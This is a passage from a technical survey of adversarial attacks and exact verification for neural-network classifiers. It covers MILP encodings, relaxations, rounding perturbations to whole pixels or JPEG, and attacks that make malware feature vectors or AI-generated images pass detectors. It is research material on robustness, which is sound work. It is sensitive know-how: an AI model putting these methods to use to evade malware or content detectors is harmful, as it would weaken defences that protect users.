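| 0.05 | found, 24 s | none exists, 99 s | none exists, 1,331 s |
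| 0.075 | found, 239 s | none exists, 436 s | none exists, 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | found, 135 s | none exists, 863 s | none exists, 14,560 s |

At points 3 and 5, the time rises steeply with the budget, probably because a larger budget leaves more units that could be active or inactive. At point 1, finding an adversarial example at a budget of 0.05 took 24 seconds, but proving that none exists at half that budget took 609 seconds. The search can stop at the first example it finds, whereas the proof must rule out every combination of unit states. Even a small greyscale image has 784 inputs instead of five, and Weng and colleagues call Reluplex computationally infeasible on a small classifier of handwritten digits.

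Sinha and colleagues avoid the hard cases by changing both the network and the attack. They use smooth units instead of ReLUs, so that the gradient of the loss changes by at most a constant K times the distance moved. They also replace the fixed budget with a penalty, so the attacker maximises L(x + d) − (γ/2)‖d‖₂². When γ is greater than K, this objective is concave in d and gradient ascent finds its maximum.

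The method needs a large penalty as well as a smooth loss, because quadratic losses are smooth and still NP-hard to maximise under an ℓ∞ budget. The large penalty keeps the perturbations small. When Sinha and colleagues lowered the penalty in a test on handwritten digits, the objective stopped being concave for more than 10% of the data. The method also needs continuous entries, because a concave objective can still be hard to maximise over integers.

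### Encoding a unit with a binary variable

An exact solver can handle a ReLU network by treating each unit's state as an unknown. This gives a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) in which each unit has a binary variable a, equal to 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. The encoding requires lower and upper bounds, l and u, on the unit's input t. For example, if t = 2x₁ − x₂ and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then t lies between −1 and 2.

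Four inequalities describe the unit:

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ t
- z ≤ ua
- z ≤ t − l(1 − a)

With l = −1 and u = 2, the last two become z ≤ 2a and z ≤ t + 1 − a. For each value of t, only the correct output is possible:

| Input t | If a = 0 | If a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | z = 0 | no solution |
| 0 | z = 0 | z = 0 |
| 1 | no solution | z = 1 |

For instance, at t = 1, setting a = 0 would require both z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 1. A unit whose bounds are both positive or both negative needs no binary variable, because its state is known.

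The rest of the attack is linear. Each unit's input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. An ℓ∞ budget and the valid range limit each entry of d separately. The margin for a given wrong label is the difference between two scores. As with linear models, the attacker solves one problem for each wrong label.

We calculate bounds for deeper layers by repeating the calculation layer by layer. To find the largest possible t, we take the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. The inputs may not be able to reach these limits at the same time, because they depend on the same pixels, so the bounds widen with depth. Wide bounds don't change the MILP's optimum, but they make the MILP slower to solve.

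### Adding integer pixels

The binary variables so far describe only the network. The entries of d are still continuous, so an exact solver may return a perturbation that an 8-bit image cannot store. To obtain whole grey levels, we write dᵢ = kᵢ/255 and require every kᵢ to be an integer. For present-or-absent features, dᵢ is a binary variable.

Requiring integer pixel values in a 28-by-28-pixel image adds 784 integer variables to those for the units. Once the solver has fixed every unit's state, the remaining problem is an easy LP if the pixels are continuous, but an integer program if they must be integers. That program has a linear condition for each unit, such as 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, and several such conditions can be hard to satisfy together. However, a solver could in principle branch on the pixels alone, because once every pixel is fixed, running the image through the network gives all the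 unit states.

### The triangle relaxation

To relax the MILP, we let each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. In the example with bounds −1 and 2, the inequality z ≤ 2a means that a is at least z/2, and z ≤ t + 1 − a means that a is at most t + 1 − z. A suitable a exists only if z/2 ≤ t + 1 − z, which simplifies to

z ≤ 2(t + 1)/3.

Together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ t, this describes a triangle in the (t, z) plane with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). At t = 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to 2/3. In general, this error is −lu/(u − l), so multiplying both bounds by ten makes it ten times as large.

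The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the unit's graph, so no convex relaxation of a single unit can be tighter. The remaining gap comes from treating units separately when they share inputs. Suppose the margin rises by z₁ + z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the outputs of units with inputs t₁ = d₁ + d₂ and t₂ = d₁ − d₂, and each entry of d lies between −1 and 1. If both units are active, the rise is 2d₁, and if only one is active, it is d₁ + d₂ or d₁ − d₂. The true maximum is therefore 2. In the relaxation, both inputs lie between −2 and 2, so each output can be as large as (t + 2)/2. These upper bounds sum to d₁ + 2, which reaches 3 when d₁ = 1. At d = (1, 0), for example, each relaxed unit can output 1.5 instead of 1.

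Weng and colleagues loosen the triangle further to make the bound faster to compute. They replace its two lower sides with one line parallel to the top, so that 2t/3 ≤ z ≤ 2(t + 1)/3 in the example with bounds −1 and 2. Each output then lies between two linear functions of the pixels, which the method computes by matrix multiplication, without an LP solver. On small networks, the method was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, and its lower bounds on the smallest perturbation were a factor of two to three below Reluplex's exact values. It also computed bounds for networks with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds on one processor core.

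Using the full triangle may not improve such bounds much. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) describes a "relaxation barrier" that Salman and colleagues observed in experiments published in 2019. Solving the convex relaxation exactly, instead of approximating it, did not significantly close the gap to the exact answer. The barrier applies to methods that relax one unit at a time. Relaxations that treat several units jointly can be tighter, as can the semidefinite bounds on ReLU networks.

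### Branch and bound

MILP solvers use the relaxation to avoid checking every combination of states. A solver first solves the LP, whose optimum is an upper bound, and uses the objective value of the best feasible perturbation found so far as a lower bound. If the bounds differ, the solver picks a fractional binary variable, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and solves both LPs. It discards any copy whose upper bound is no higher than the lower bound.

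In the two-unit example, running d = (1, 0) through the actual network gives a rise of 2. The search then goes as follows:

| States fixed | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | split on the first unit |
| First inactive | 2 | discard |
| First active | 3 | split on the second unit |
| First active, second inactive | 2 | discard |
| Both active | 2 | discard |

This proves that 2 is the optimum. The proof took five LPs, one more than solving all four combinations directly, so branch and bound saves no work on such a small problem. It helps in larger networks, where discarding one copy early can eliminate millions of combinations. In the worst case, it still has to examine exponentially many of them.

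The same procedure also handles integer pixels. If the LP returns k₁ = 3.4, the solver requires k₁ ≤ 3 in one copy and k₁ ≥ 4 in the other. Justin and colleagues note that modern solvers typically find good solutions within seconds, so an attacker who stops early will often have a strong perturbation, even without a proof that it is optimal.

### An attack on binarised networks

Binarised networks restrict the weights to −1 and 1 and replace each ReLU with a sign function, which outputs 1 if its input t is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. This saves memory and power on small devices. The sign function also makes the scores constant over whole regions of the input, with jumps at the boundaries, so the gradient is zero or undefined everywhere. FGSM therefore needs a substitute gradient, taken from a version of the network in which each unit outputs t when t lies between −1 and 1.

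Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, show that the substitute can behave quite differently from the real network. They attack the real one with a MILP that maximises the score of a chosen wrong label minus the score of the original prediction, under an ℓ∞ budget. A unit with binary variable a outputs 2a − 1 and needs only two inequalities:

t ≤ ua and t ≥ l(1 − a).

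Setting a = 1 forces t ≥ 0, and setting a = 0 forces t ≤ 0. All the binary variables describe units, and the perturbation is continuous.

The relaxation is very weak. With bounds of −1 and 2 and an input of t = 0, it allows every output from −1 to 1. Even at t = 1, where the true output is 1, it allows anything from 0 to 1. Khalil and colleagues think this weakness largely explains how quickly the running time grew. With a budget of 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, the solver solved every instance to optimality for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, taking 27 seconds on average. Doubling the layer width raised the average to 777 seconds, and at larger budgets most runs reached the 1,800-second limit.

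They therefore developed a faster method called IProp, which works backwards from the output:

1. For each unit in the last hidden layer, find the output that would most help the wrong label. This depends only on the unit's weights to the two scores, and if they are equal, the unit does not matter.
2. Choose a target made up of the units that already have their ideal output and a small random group of those that do not.
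3. Solve a small integer program for the outputs of the previous layer that would meet as many targets as possible. Repeat this for each earlier hidden layer.
4. Solve a last program for a perturbation within the budget that produces as many as possible of the outputs wanted in the first hidden layer.
5. Run the perturbed image through the real network, keep the perturbation if it improves the objective, and return to step 2.

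Aiming for every ideal output at once would usually fail, because no small perturbation could produce them all. The random group starts at 5% of the layer's width and halves after every five rounds without improvement. When several solutions in step 3 meet the same number of targets, IProp uses the one closest to the network's current outputs, which should be easier to reach.

The programs in steps 3 and 4 are still NP-hard, by reduction from MAX-SAT, the problem of making as many clauses true as possible. But each involves only one layer, and the solver usually finished within a few seconds for layers of 100 to 500 units. IProp as a whole is a local search and gives no upper bound on what a better attack could achieve.

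Khalil and colleagues compared the MILP, IProp and a repeated version of FGSM on 100 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. The networks had two to five hidden layers, and the target was always the label with the second-highest score. On small networks with small budgets, IProp changed the prediction almost as often as the exact MILP, and it beat FGSM on nearly all the networks and budgets. FGSM improved little after about 30 seconds, and IProp typically overtook it a few seconds later. IProp did better still when it started from a perturbation that FGSM had found in five seconds.

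The time limits make the comparison with the MILP harder to interpret. Khalil and colleagues describe a three-minute limit for all methods, but the 777-second average is possible only under the 1,800-second limit they mention for the MILP. IProp's advantage over FGSM comes from networks without a useful gradient, so it does not show that FGSM is equally weak on ReLU networks.

An exact attack on 8-bit images would also require integer variables for the pixels in the MILP. With a budget of 0.01, each entry of the perturbation could then take at most five values.

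### How far exact solvers reach in 2026

Recent work applies exact optimisation to attacks on training data, which are harder to encode because the model's parameters change along with the data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) encodes the attack, every training step and the final test in one program. Some binary variables record which data points the attacker changes, and others record the state of each ReLU or similar function. The program also contains quadratic constraints because training multiplies parameters by data.

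All the models in the experiments had a single linear layer. In one test, the attacker could flip a limited number of labels in an artificial dataset of 100 training points. With an hour per problem and eight processor threads, a commercial solver proved optimality for up to five flips. For six or more, it ran out of time but still returned a valid upper bound on the damage. The number of ways to choose which labels to flip rises from about 75 million for five flips to about 1.2 billion for six. Existing relaxation-based methods gave only the trivial guarantee of 0% test accuracy in these experiments. The exact results hold for a fixed starting point and order of the training data, so a different random seed requires a new calculation.

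Sosnin and colleagues also tested which improvements helped. On a dataset of 80 flowers with eight points under attack, tighter bounds on the model's scores made the upper bound fall faster but hardly affected the search for a better attack. A local search, which swapped poisoned points and retrained the model on a GPU, found strong attacks quickly. Combining the tighter bounds with the local search greatly reduced the time needed to prove an attack optimal.

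The way a problem is written can matter as much as the solver. Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FormuEvo*, point out that equivalent formulations can differ in running time by orders of magnitude, and that additions meant to strengthen a formulation can slow down a modern solver. They use language models to propose and revise formulations, then keep those the solver finishes fastest. Neural network verification is one of their seven test problems, and the largest speed-up across all seven was 5.5 times. If each additional undecided unit doubled the running time, as can happen in the worst case, that speed-up would let the solver handle only two more units in the same time.

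## What does rounding to whole pixel values cost?

An exact solver can require every pixel to change by a whole number of grey levels. Most attacks on images instead treat pixel values as real numbers, so a pixel that started at 100 may end at 100.26. Software rounds this to 100 when it saves the image, so the classifier receives a different image from the one the attack produced. The attacker has to run the network again on the rounded image to find out whether the attack still works.

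*What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) examined 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two 2019 conferences and found only three that clearly worked with whole pixel values. One defence of using fractional values is that an attacker might feed numbers straight into the model, as the rules of a 2017 competition allowed. Bonnet and colleagues reply that an attacker normally has to submit a file that somebody else's software will read, and that someone able to inject arbitrary numbers would have no reason to keep them between 0 and 1. They add that a defender could block most published attacks by rejecting any input with fractional pixel values.

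### When rounding is harmless and when it is fatal

Saving the image does not change it if an ℓ∞ attack moves every pixel by a whole number of levels. FGSM does this with a budget of 8/255, or with any budget rounded down to a whole number of levels.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack usually spreads small changes over the whole image. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 entries, so spreading an ℓ2 norm of 100 grey levels evenly changes each entry by 100/√150,528, or about 0.26. Every change rounds to zero, and the saved image is identical to the original. On a 28 by 28 greyscale image, the same norm changes each entry by about 3.6 levels, which rounds to 4.

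Real perturbations are less even. Suppose the attacker moves along a gradient whose entries are normally distributed. At a norm of 100, about 5% of the changes exceed half a level and round to a full level, while the rest round to zero. The rounded perturbation still has a norm of about 89, but only 47% of the linear gain it had before rounding. At a norm of 50, about 16 of the 150,528 changes remain nonzero.

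Bonnet and colleagues make a similar calculation for a perturbation in a random direction on a 299-by-299-pixel image. They find that rounding shrinks the perturbation if its root-mean-square change is below about 0.28 levels and enlarges it otherwise. The switch is abrupt for FGSM, where rounding cancels the attack when ε is below half a level and raises an ε of 0.6 to 1.

### Rounding after the attack has finished

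Bu, Duan and colleagues, in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, analysed 35 methods for finding adversarial images and concluded that rounding could affect 29 of them. They then ran 20 publicly available tools and converted the results to whole pixel values with each tool's own procedure. Fourteen tools lost some of their successful adversarial images in the conversion, and eight lost more than half. The table shows six of the tools.

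| Tool | Images | Success before conversion | Success after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, a repeated FGSM with whole-level steps | ImageNet | 100% | 100% |
| FGSM | MNIST | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| L-BFGS, an early optimisation attack | ImageNet | 100% | 77% |
| DeepFool, which steps to the nearest linearised boundary | ImageNet | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack | ImageNet | 100% | 10% |
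| MIPVerify, an exact solver | MNIST | 42% | 0% |

The tools attacked different networks with different settings, so Bu and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the tools. The ImageNet tests used 100 photographs, one from each of 100 categories.

FGSM's small loss came from a budget of 0.3, which is 76.5 grey levels. Changing the budget to 76/255 removed the loss. Most other tools had no setting that would do this. Larger perturbations or more confident misclassifications helped a few, but made the changes more visible or the attack slower.

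MIPVerify solves the continuous problem exactly, but none of the adversarial examples it found remained adversarial after conversion to 8-bit images. This is probably because a solver that minimizes the perturbation stops right at the boundary between two labels. Only MIPVerify's proofs that no adversarial example exists still hold for whole pixel values.

BIM can run into the same problem. After running the attack, the software package Foolbox can search between the original image and the attacked one for the point where the label changes. Bu and colleagues found that, with this search switched on, rounding undid 90% of BIM's successful attacks.

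### Rounding up or down by the gradient

An attacker who rounds each pixel to the nearest level ignores the effect on the loss. If the attack leaves a pixel at 100.26, the attacker can save it as either 100 or 101. To maximise the linearised loss over all 2ⁿ ways to round n fractional pixels, the attacker rounds a pixel up where the gradient at the attacked image is positive and down where it is negative.

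*DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this rule on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the success rates of Carlini and Wagner's attack after four kinds of rounding.

| Network | Nearest level | Always down | By gradient sign | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 24.6% | 82.0% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 27.2% | 79.0% | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| VGG16 | 33.7% | 75.3% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

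The full method adds a second step for images on which gradient rounding fails. This step averages the gradient as every entry rises by one level, uses the average to estimate each entry's contribution, and raises the 20% of entries with the highest estimates. It then does the same for reductions.

Always rounding down ignores the gradient, yet it did far better than rounding to the nearest level, probably because it makes small perturbations larger. If a pixel starts at 100, a perturbed value of 100.3 rounds down to 100, which removes the change, but 99.7 rounds down to 99, which increases the change to a full level. If half of 150,528 entries move by one level, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is about 274, even if it was 100 before rounding.

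Gradient rounding enlarges small perturbations in the same way. When Bonnet and colleagues applied it to FGSM with ε below one level, the root-mean-square change was about 0.7 levels regardless of ε. They inferred that about half of the pixels had returned to their original values and the rest had moved by a full level. Success rates alone therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from better directions and how much from larger changes. Gradient rounding keeps an ℓ∞ perturbation within its budget if the budget is a whole number of levels, but it can exceed an ℓ2 budget.

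The benefit was much smaller when Zhu and colleagues computed perturbations on one network and used them against others. The full method beat the simpler rounding rules in about 99% of these comparisons, but raised the success rate by only about one percentage point on average.

### Repairing the image one pixel at a time

When rounding to the nearest whole pixel values made their attack fail, Carlini and Wagner ran a greedy search over neighbouring whole-valued images, changing one pixel at a time. They reported that this search never failed for any of their attacks.

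On 200 MNIST digits, Bu and colleagues tested a version of the search supplied by Carlini. When the attack only had to cause any mistake, it succeeded 88% of the time after rounding alone and 100% with the search. When it had to produce a chosen wrong label, the search raised the success rate from 75% to 100%. In a separate test, the search did not increase the distortion.

The search needs many gradient calculations, which makes it hard to use against a model whose internals are hidden. It can also stop too early, because changing two pixels together may raise the loss when neither change does alone. On a large image, trying every one-level change once would take about 300,000 runs of the network, so a practical search has to use the gradient to choose which changes to try.

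### Balancing distortion against success

The method of Bonnet and colleagues looks for the smallest distortion that keeps the image adversarial. It starts from the fractional perturbation u that an attack has produced and chooses a whole number eᵢ for each entry, either uᵢ rounded down or uᵢ rounded up. The margin here is the probability of the wrong label that the attack was heading for, minus that of the true label, and hᵢ is its gradient at the attacked image. The method minimises

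e₁² + … + eₙ² − λ(h₁e₁ + … + hₙeₙ),

where λ ≥ 0 sets the value of a higher margin relative to a smaller distortion. Each entry has its own term, so the method can solve the problem one entry at a time. If uᵢ = 0.3, the choice is between 0 and 1, and moving to 1 adds 1 to the squared distortion. It is worthwhile if λhᵢ is at least 1. If uᵢ = 1.2, moving from 1 to 2 adds 4 − 1 = 3, so λhᵢ must be at least 3.

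At λ = 0, every entry rounds towards the original image. As λ grows without limit, the method turns into gradient rounding. In between, entries switch in order of the extra distortion they cause per unit of margin gained. Suppose u = (0.3, −0.4, 1.2) and h = (0.05, −0.02, 0.04):

| λ | Rounded perturbation | Squared distortion | Gain in linearised margin over λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
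| 20 to 50 | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.05 |
| 50 to 75 | (1, −1, 1) | 3 | 0.07 |
| Above 75 | (1, −1, 2) | 6 | 0.11 |

If the attack needs a gain of 0.06, the method returns (1, −1, 1), which is the best choice. If it needs 0.08, the method goes on to (1, −1, 2), which has a squared distortion of 6, although (1, 0, 2) would give a gain of 0.09 with a squared distortion of 5. As in the knapsack problem, taking the changes in greedy order can miss the best combination, though the loss is slight when there are thousands of small changes.

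To choose λ, the method sorts the values of λ at which entries switch and binary-searches them. It tests each candidate on the real network because Bonnet and colleagues found that the linearised margin is often inaccurate for ordinary networks. On ImageNet photographs, the search needed at most 18 runs of the network, plus one gradient calculation. The search is guaranteed to find the smallest successful λ only if the true margin crosses zero just once as λ rises.

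The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks: ResNet-18, the deeper ResNet-50, and a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks. On ResNet-18, rounding to the nearest level sharply reduced the success rates of all four attacks, while the proposed method nearly preserved the success rates of the fractional versions. It even improved FGSM. At a root-mean-square change of 0.4 levels, FGSM succeeded about 10 percentage points more often than without rounding, because the method could undo changes that contributed little.

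Four of their examples, attacked with an ℓ2 version of PGD, show what the repair cost. The numbers are root-mean-square changes in grey levels.

| Photograph | ResNet-50, nearest level | ResNet-50, their method | Resistant network, nearest level | Resistant network, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 0.23 | 0.32 | 7.16 | 6.91 |
| Baseball | 0.31 | 0.51 | 9.84 | 9.68 |
| Zebra | 0.33 | 0.42 | 9.09 | 8.79 |
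| School bus | 0.33 | 0.45 | 12.06 | 11.82 |

All eight images rounded by the paper's method fooled the network, but only one of the eight rounded to the nearest level did, the zebra on the resistant network. The paper's method increased the distortion by about 27% to 65% on ResNet-50 and reduced it slightly on the resistant network. The four pictures tested were among the worst cases for visible distortion on the resistant network, so they are not typical.

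An attack can also round after every step, so that later steps make up for the rounding errors. The DDN attack does this by rounding to the nearest level. Bonnet and colleagues got better results by running DDN without rounding and applying their method at the end, and better still by using a version of their method at every step. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) allows a choice of four or more whole numbers per entry instead of two, so an entry can move further from its fractional value.

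### Why Carlini and Wagner saw only a slight effect

Carlini and Wagner wrote that rounding would "slightly degrade the quality" of an adversarial example, but Bonnet and colleagues found that it almost always stopped the example from being adversarial. Much of the difference comes from the size of the images. When changes are large compared with a grey level, the rounding error in each entry is uniformly distributed between −½ and ½. The ℓ2 norm of the total error is then about √(n/12) for an image with n entries, which is 8 grey levels for an MNIST digit and 112 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

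Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 perturbations on MNIST averaged nearly 500 grey levels even for the easiest target labels, about 60 times the rounding error. On ImageNet, successful perturbations can be smaller than the error that rounding would normally add. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports the same pattern when comparing attacks with and without whole pixel values. Requiring whole values makes almost no difference when the distortion is large, especially on small images, but causes more failures when it is low.

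The norm matters because an ℓ∞ attack can use whole-level steps, whereas the steps of an ℓ2 attack follow the gradient and are almost always fractional. But rounding can still weaken an ℓ∞ attack that doesn't use fixed steps, such as Carlini and Wagner's, which looks for the smallest possible change. In tests by Bu and colleagues, rounding reduced that attack's success rate from 100% to 88% on MNIST and to 68% on ImageNet.

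Perturbation size does not fully explain the effect of rounding either. Three of the four photographs on the resistant network stopped being adversarial after rounding, although their pixels had changed by 7 to 12 levels. PGD had searched for the smallest budget that worked, which left the images close to the decision boundary, where a small error can restore the correct label. Being close to the boundary also makes such images easy to repair. Carlini and Wagner described the effect of rounding as slight, but they always measured success on whole-level images and repaired failures when necessary, so rounding may still have caused a large loss before repair.

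### Searching only among whole levels

The rounding problem does not arise if the attack never leaves the grid. Bu and colleagues built an attack called DFA that works this way and needs only the probabilities the classifier reports, without gradients. It begins with five random whole-level perturbations and repeats four steps:

1. Rank the perturbations by how close they come to changing the label, and call the best two good and the other three bad.
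2. Copy one of the good perturbations and pick a few entries at random, ten for an ImageNet photograph.
3. For each of these entries, check whether the bad perturbations mostly have higher or lower values than the good one. Narrow the allowed range on that side, then draw a new whole number from what remains.
4. Make three such copies, test them on the classifier, and keep the best five perturbations found so far.

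For ImageNet, DFA searches over a grid of 100 by 100 pixels and enlarges the result to the full image, which reduces the unknowns from 268,203 to 30,000. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10 levels, it changed the label of 99% of 100 photographs and produced a chosen wrong label for 96%. The best rival attack without access to gradients scored 93% and 84% after rounding. DFA used about 4,700 queries per photograph to produce any wrong label and about 12,700 to produce a chosen one.

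BIM, which uses gradients and whole-level steps, did slightly better, with 100% and 99%. So an attacker who knows the network has little reason to give up gradients to keep pixel values whole. On a well-known MNIST network trained to resist attacks, DFA succeeded on 10.5% of 200 digits, the same ones as the best published attack with full access to the network. This agreement suggests that the attacks missed few easy successes, but neither attack proves that the other digits are safe.

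### Images saved as JPEG

Saving an image as a JPEG rounds it more coarsely. The format divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed number and rounds the result to an integer. The divisors are usually larger for fine patterns, so compression can erase fine detail even from a perturbation made of whole grey levels. Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos argue in *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* that this severely limits where attacks can be used, since almost every web application relies on JPEG.

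An attacker who controls the file can choose the stored integers directly. In *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2022) extend their rounding method to JPEG and add a limit on the largest pixel change. They report that the rounding adds no distortion and that the resulting images also challenge defences that rely on JPEG compression.

If a website compresses an image after the attacker uploads it, the attacker cannot choose the final pixel values, but larger perturbations can still work. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tests attacks that make AI-generated images pass as real, with perturbation budgets of 2 to 8, apparently in grey levels. Compression at quality 90 made three detectors only slightly more accurate under attack. Stronger compression eventually cancelled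 this benefit because it also made the detectors worse at telling real images from generated ones.

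## How are perturbations computed when each entry has only two options?

Rounding can move a present-or-absent feature much further, relative to its range, than it moves a pixel. The gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker calculated it, so it may not predict the effect of such a jump. Suppose the loss depends on one feature through 1 − 2|x − ½|, the penalty term from the 3-SAT network. The loss is 0 whether the feature is absent or present, and 1 halfway between. An attack on the relaxed problem moves x to ½ and raises the loss by 1, but no allowed perturbation raises it at all. If x were an 8-bit pixel, rounding ½ to the nearest level would still leave a rise of 0.996.

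### Four attacks on binary feature vectors

Al-Dujaili and colleagues compared four attacks in which the attacker may add features but not remove them. In the formulas below, gⱼ is the derivative of the loss with respect to feature j at the current point, and n is the number of features. Every attack starts from the original vector.

Two of the attacks run a repeated FGSM on the relaxed problem and round at the end. In each of k rounds, every entry moves by a small step ε and stays between 0 and 1:

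xⱼ ← min(1, max(0, xⱼ + ε sign(gⱼ))).

- Threshold rounding sets feature j to 1 if its final value exceeds a fixed α, such as ½, and to 0 otherwise.
- Randomised rounding draws a separate threshold for each feature, uniformly between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.7 becomes 1 with a probability of 70%.

Both then restore any original feature that the search removed, and return the original vector if rounding has lowered the loss.

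The other two attacks visit only binary vectors. Flipping feature j changes the linearised loss by hⱼ = (1 − 2xⱼ)gⱼ, because the flip adds 1 to an absent feature and subtracts 1 from a present one.

- Bit gradient ascent flips every feature for which hⱼ is at least ‖g‖₂/√n.
- Bit coordinate ascent flips only the feature with the largest hⱼ.

Bit gradient ascent and bit coordinate ascent both restore the original features after each round and return the vector with the highest loss that they visited. The limit ‖g‖₂/√n is the root-mean-square size of the gradient entries. If all three features are absent and the gradient is (5, 4, 1), the limit is 3.74, so bit gradient ascent adds the first two features, while bit coordinate ascent adds only the first.

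Al-Dujaili and colleagues used 50 rounds with ε = 0.02, just enough to move an entry from 0 to 1. Since each step uses only the sign of the derivative, the final value reflects how consistently the derivative was positive, not how large it was. A feature that ends at 0.4, for example, might have moved up in 35 rounds and down in 15. The relaxed search can also push original features towards 0 and compute later gradients from those lowered values, although the last step restores the features.

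### Rounding the vector (0.7, 0.4, 0.9)

Suppose that all three features were absent at first and the relaxed attack ends at (0.7, 0.4, 0.9). Threshold rounding at ½ always returns (1, 0, 1). Randomised rounding can return any of the eight binary vectors:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 37.8% |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 25.2% |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 16.2% |
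| (0, 1, 1) | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 10.8% |
| The other four | 10.0% in total |

If the loss is linear in each feature when the others are fixed, its average after randomised rounding equals its value at the relaxed solution, because each feature is rounded independently. Some possible rounding is therefore at least as good as the relaxed solution, and repeated draws may find it. Quadratic losses with a zero diagonal are linear in this sense, but ReLU networks generally aren't. For example, a ReLU network can compute 1 − 2|x − ½|, which is 1 at x = ½ but 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1.

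Like rounding to the nearest integers, randomised rounding can exceed a budget. The three values sum to 2, so randomised rounding adds two features on average, but it adds three in 25.2% of draws. Al-Dujaili and colleagues set no budget, so they did not face this problem.

### How the four attacks performed

Their network had three hidden layers of 300 ReLUs and took 22,761 features. It missed 8.1% of 3,800 malicious test vectors before any attack. They also trained four more networks, each on the output of one of the attacks. The table gives the percentage of malicious vectors that each network labelled as harmless.

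| Network trained on | Threshold rounding | Randomised rounding | Bit gradient ascent | Bit coordinate ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified vectors | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 |
| Threshold rounding | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 |
| Randomised rounding | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Bit gradient ascent | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| Bit coordinate ascent | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 |

On the undefended network, three of the attacks succeeded so often that the test cannot rank them. On the other networks, neither rounding rule was consistently stronger.

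Bit coordinate ascent can add at most 50 features in 50 rounds, but this limit alone does not explain its low score. An older attack by Grosse and colleagues, which also adds one feature at a time but maximises the score for "harmless", reached 99.7%. The published formula for bit coordinate ascent is also weak because, if the largest hⱼ belongs to an original feature, the attack removes that feature, restores it and then selects it again in every later round.

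The older attack also got 99.2% of the vectors past the network trained on threshold rounding, although only 6.4% of the attacks that network was trained on had succeeded. Randomised rounding produced the most resistant network, but the older attack still succeeded against it 35.0% of the time.

### Does the rounding rule matter?

Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, ran the same four attacks on two other datasets and concluded that the rounding rule "matters little". Attacks using either rounding rule succeeded on 15% of malicious vectors in a large Android dataset, reduced to 500 features, and on 100% in a dataset of 398 apps. Bit gradient ascent caused no errors on either dataset beyond those the networks already made.

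On the Android data, both rules changed 7.16 features on average. This suggests that most entries were already 0 or 1 before rounding, since the two rules give the same result for those values. Neither rule came close to the worst case, since the attack by Grosse and colleagues succeeded on 32.8% of the same vectors with an average of 1.89 changes.

Rounding matters much more when the relaxed attack leaves many small fractions. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, proposed prioritized binary rounding. It starts from the original vector and flips features one at a time, in order of how far the relaxed attack moved them, largest first, until the network's decision changes. If the original vector is (0, 0, 0) and the relaxed attack returns (0.7, 0.4, 0.9), the method tries (0, 0, 1), then (1, 0, 1), then (1, 1,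 1). It runs the network at most once per feature.

They compared it with threshold and randomised rounding on Android apps with 10,000 features. The relaxed solutions came from Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack and from σ-zero, an attack that tries to change as few entries as possible. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Network | ℓ2 attack, prioritized | ℓ2 attack, next best rule | σ-zero, prioritized | σ-zero, next best rule |
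|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100 | 49.45 | 100 | 94.88 |
| Trained on randomised rounding | 68.36 | 26.10 | 85.95 | 78.64 |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks | 65.37 | 37.18 | 92.56 | 81.31 |
| PAD-SMA, which adds a detector of attacks | 36.82 | 8.25 | 79.64 | 69.91 |

As with pixels, ordinary rounding erases most of the ℓ2 attack's many small changes. σ-zero concentrates its changes on a few features, so rounding erases less of its perturbation.

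Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also built an attack, σ-binary, that rounds during the search. It minimises the network's evidence for the correct label plus an approximate count of the changes, divided by n. The approximate count is

d₁²/(d₁² + σ) + … + dₙ²/(dₙ² + σ),

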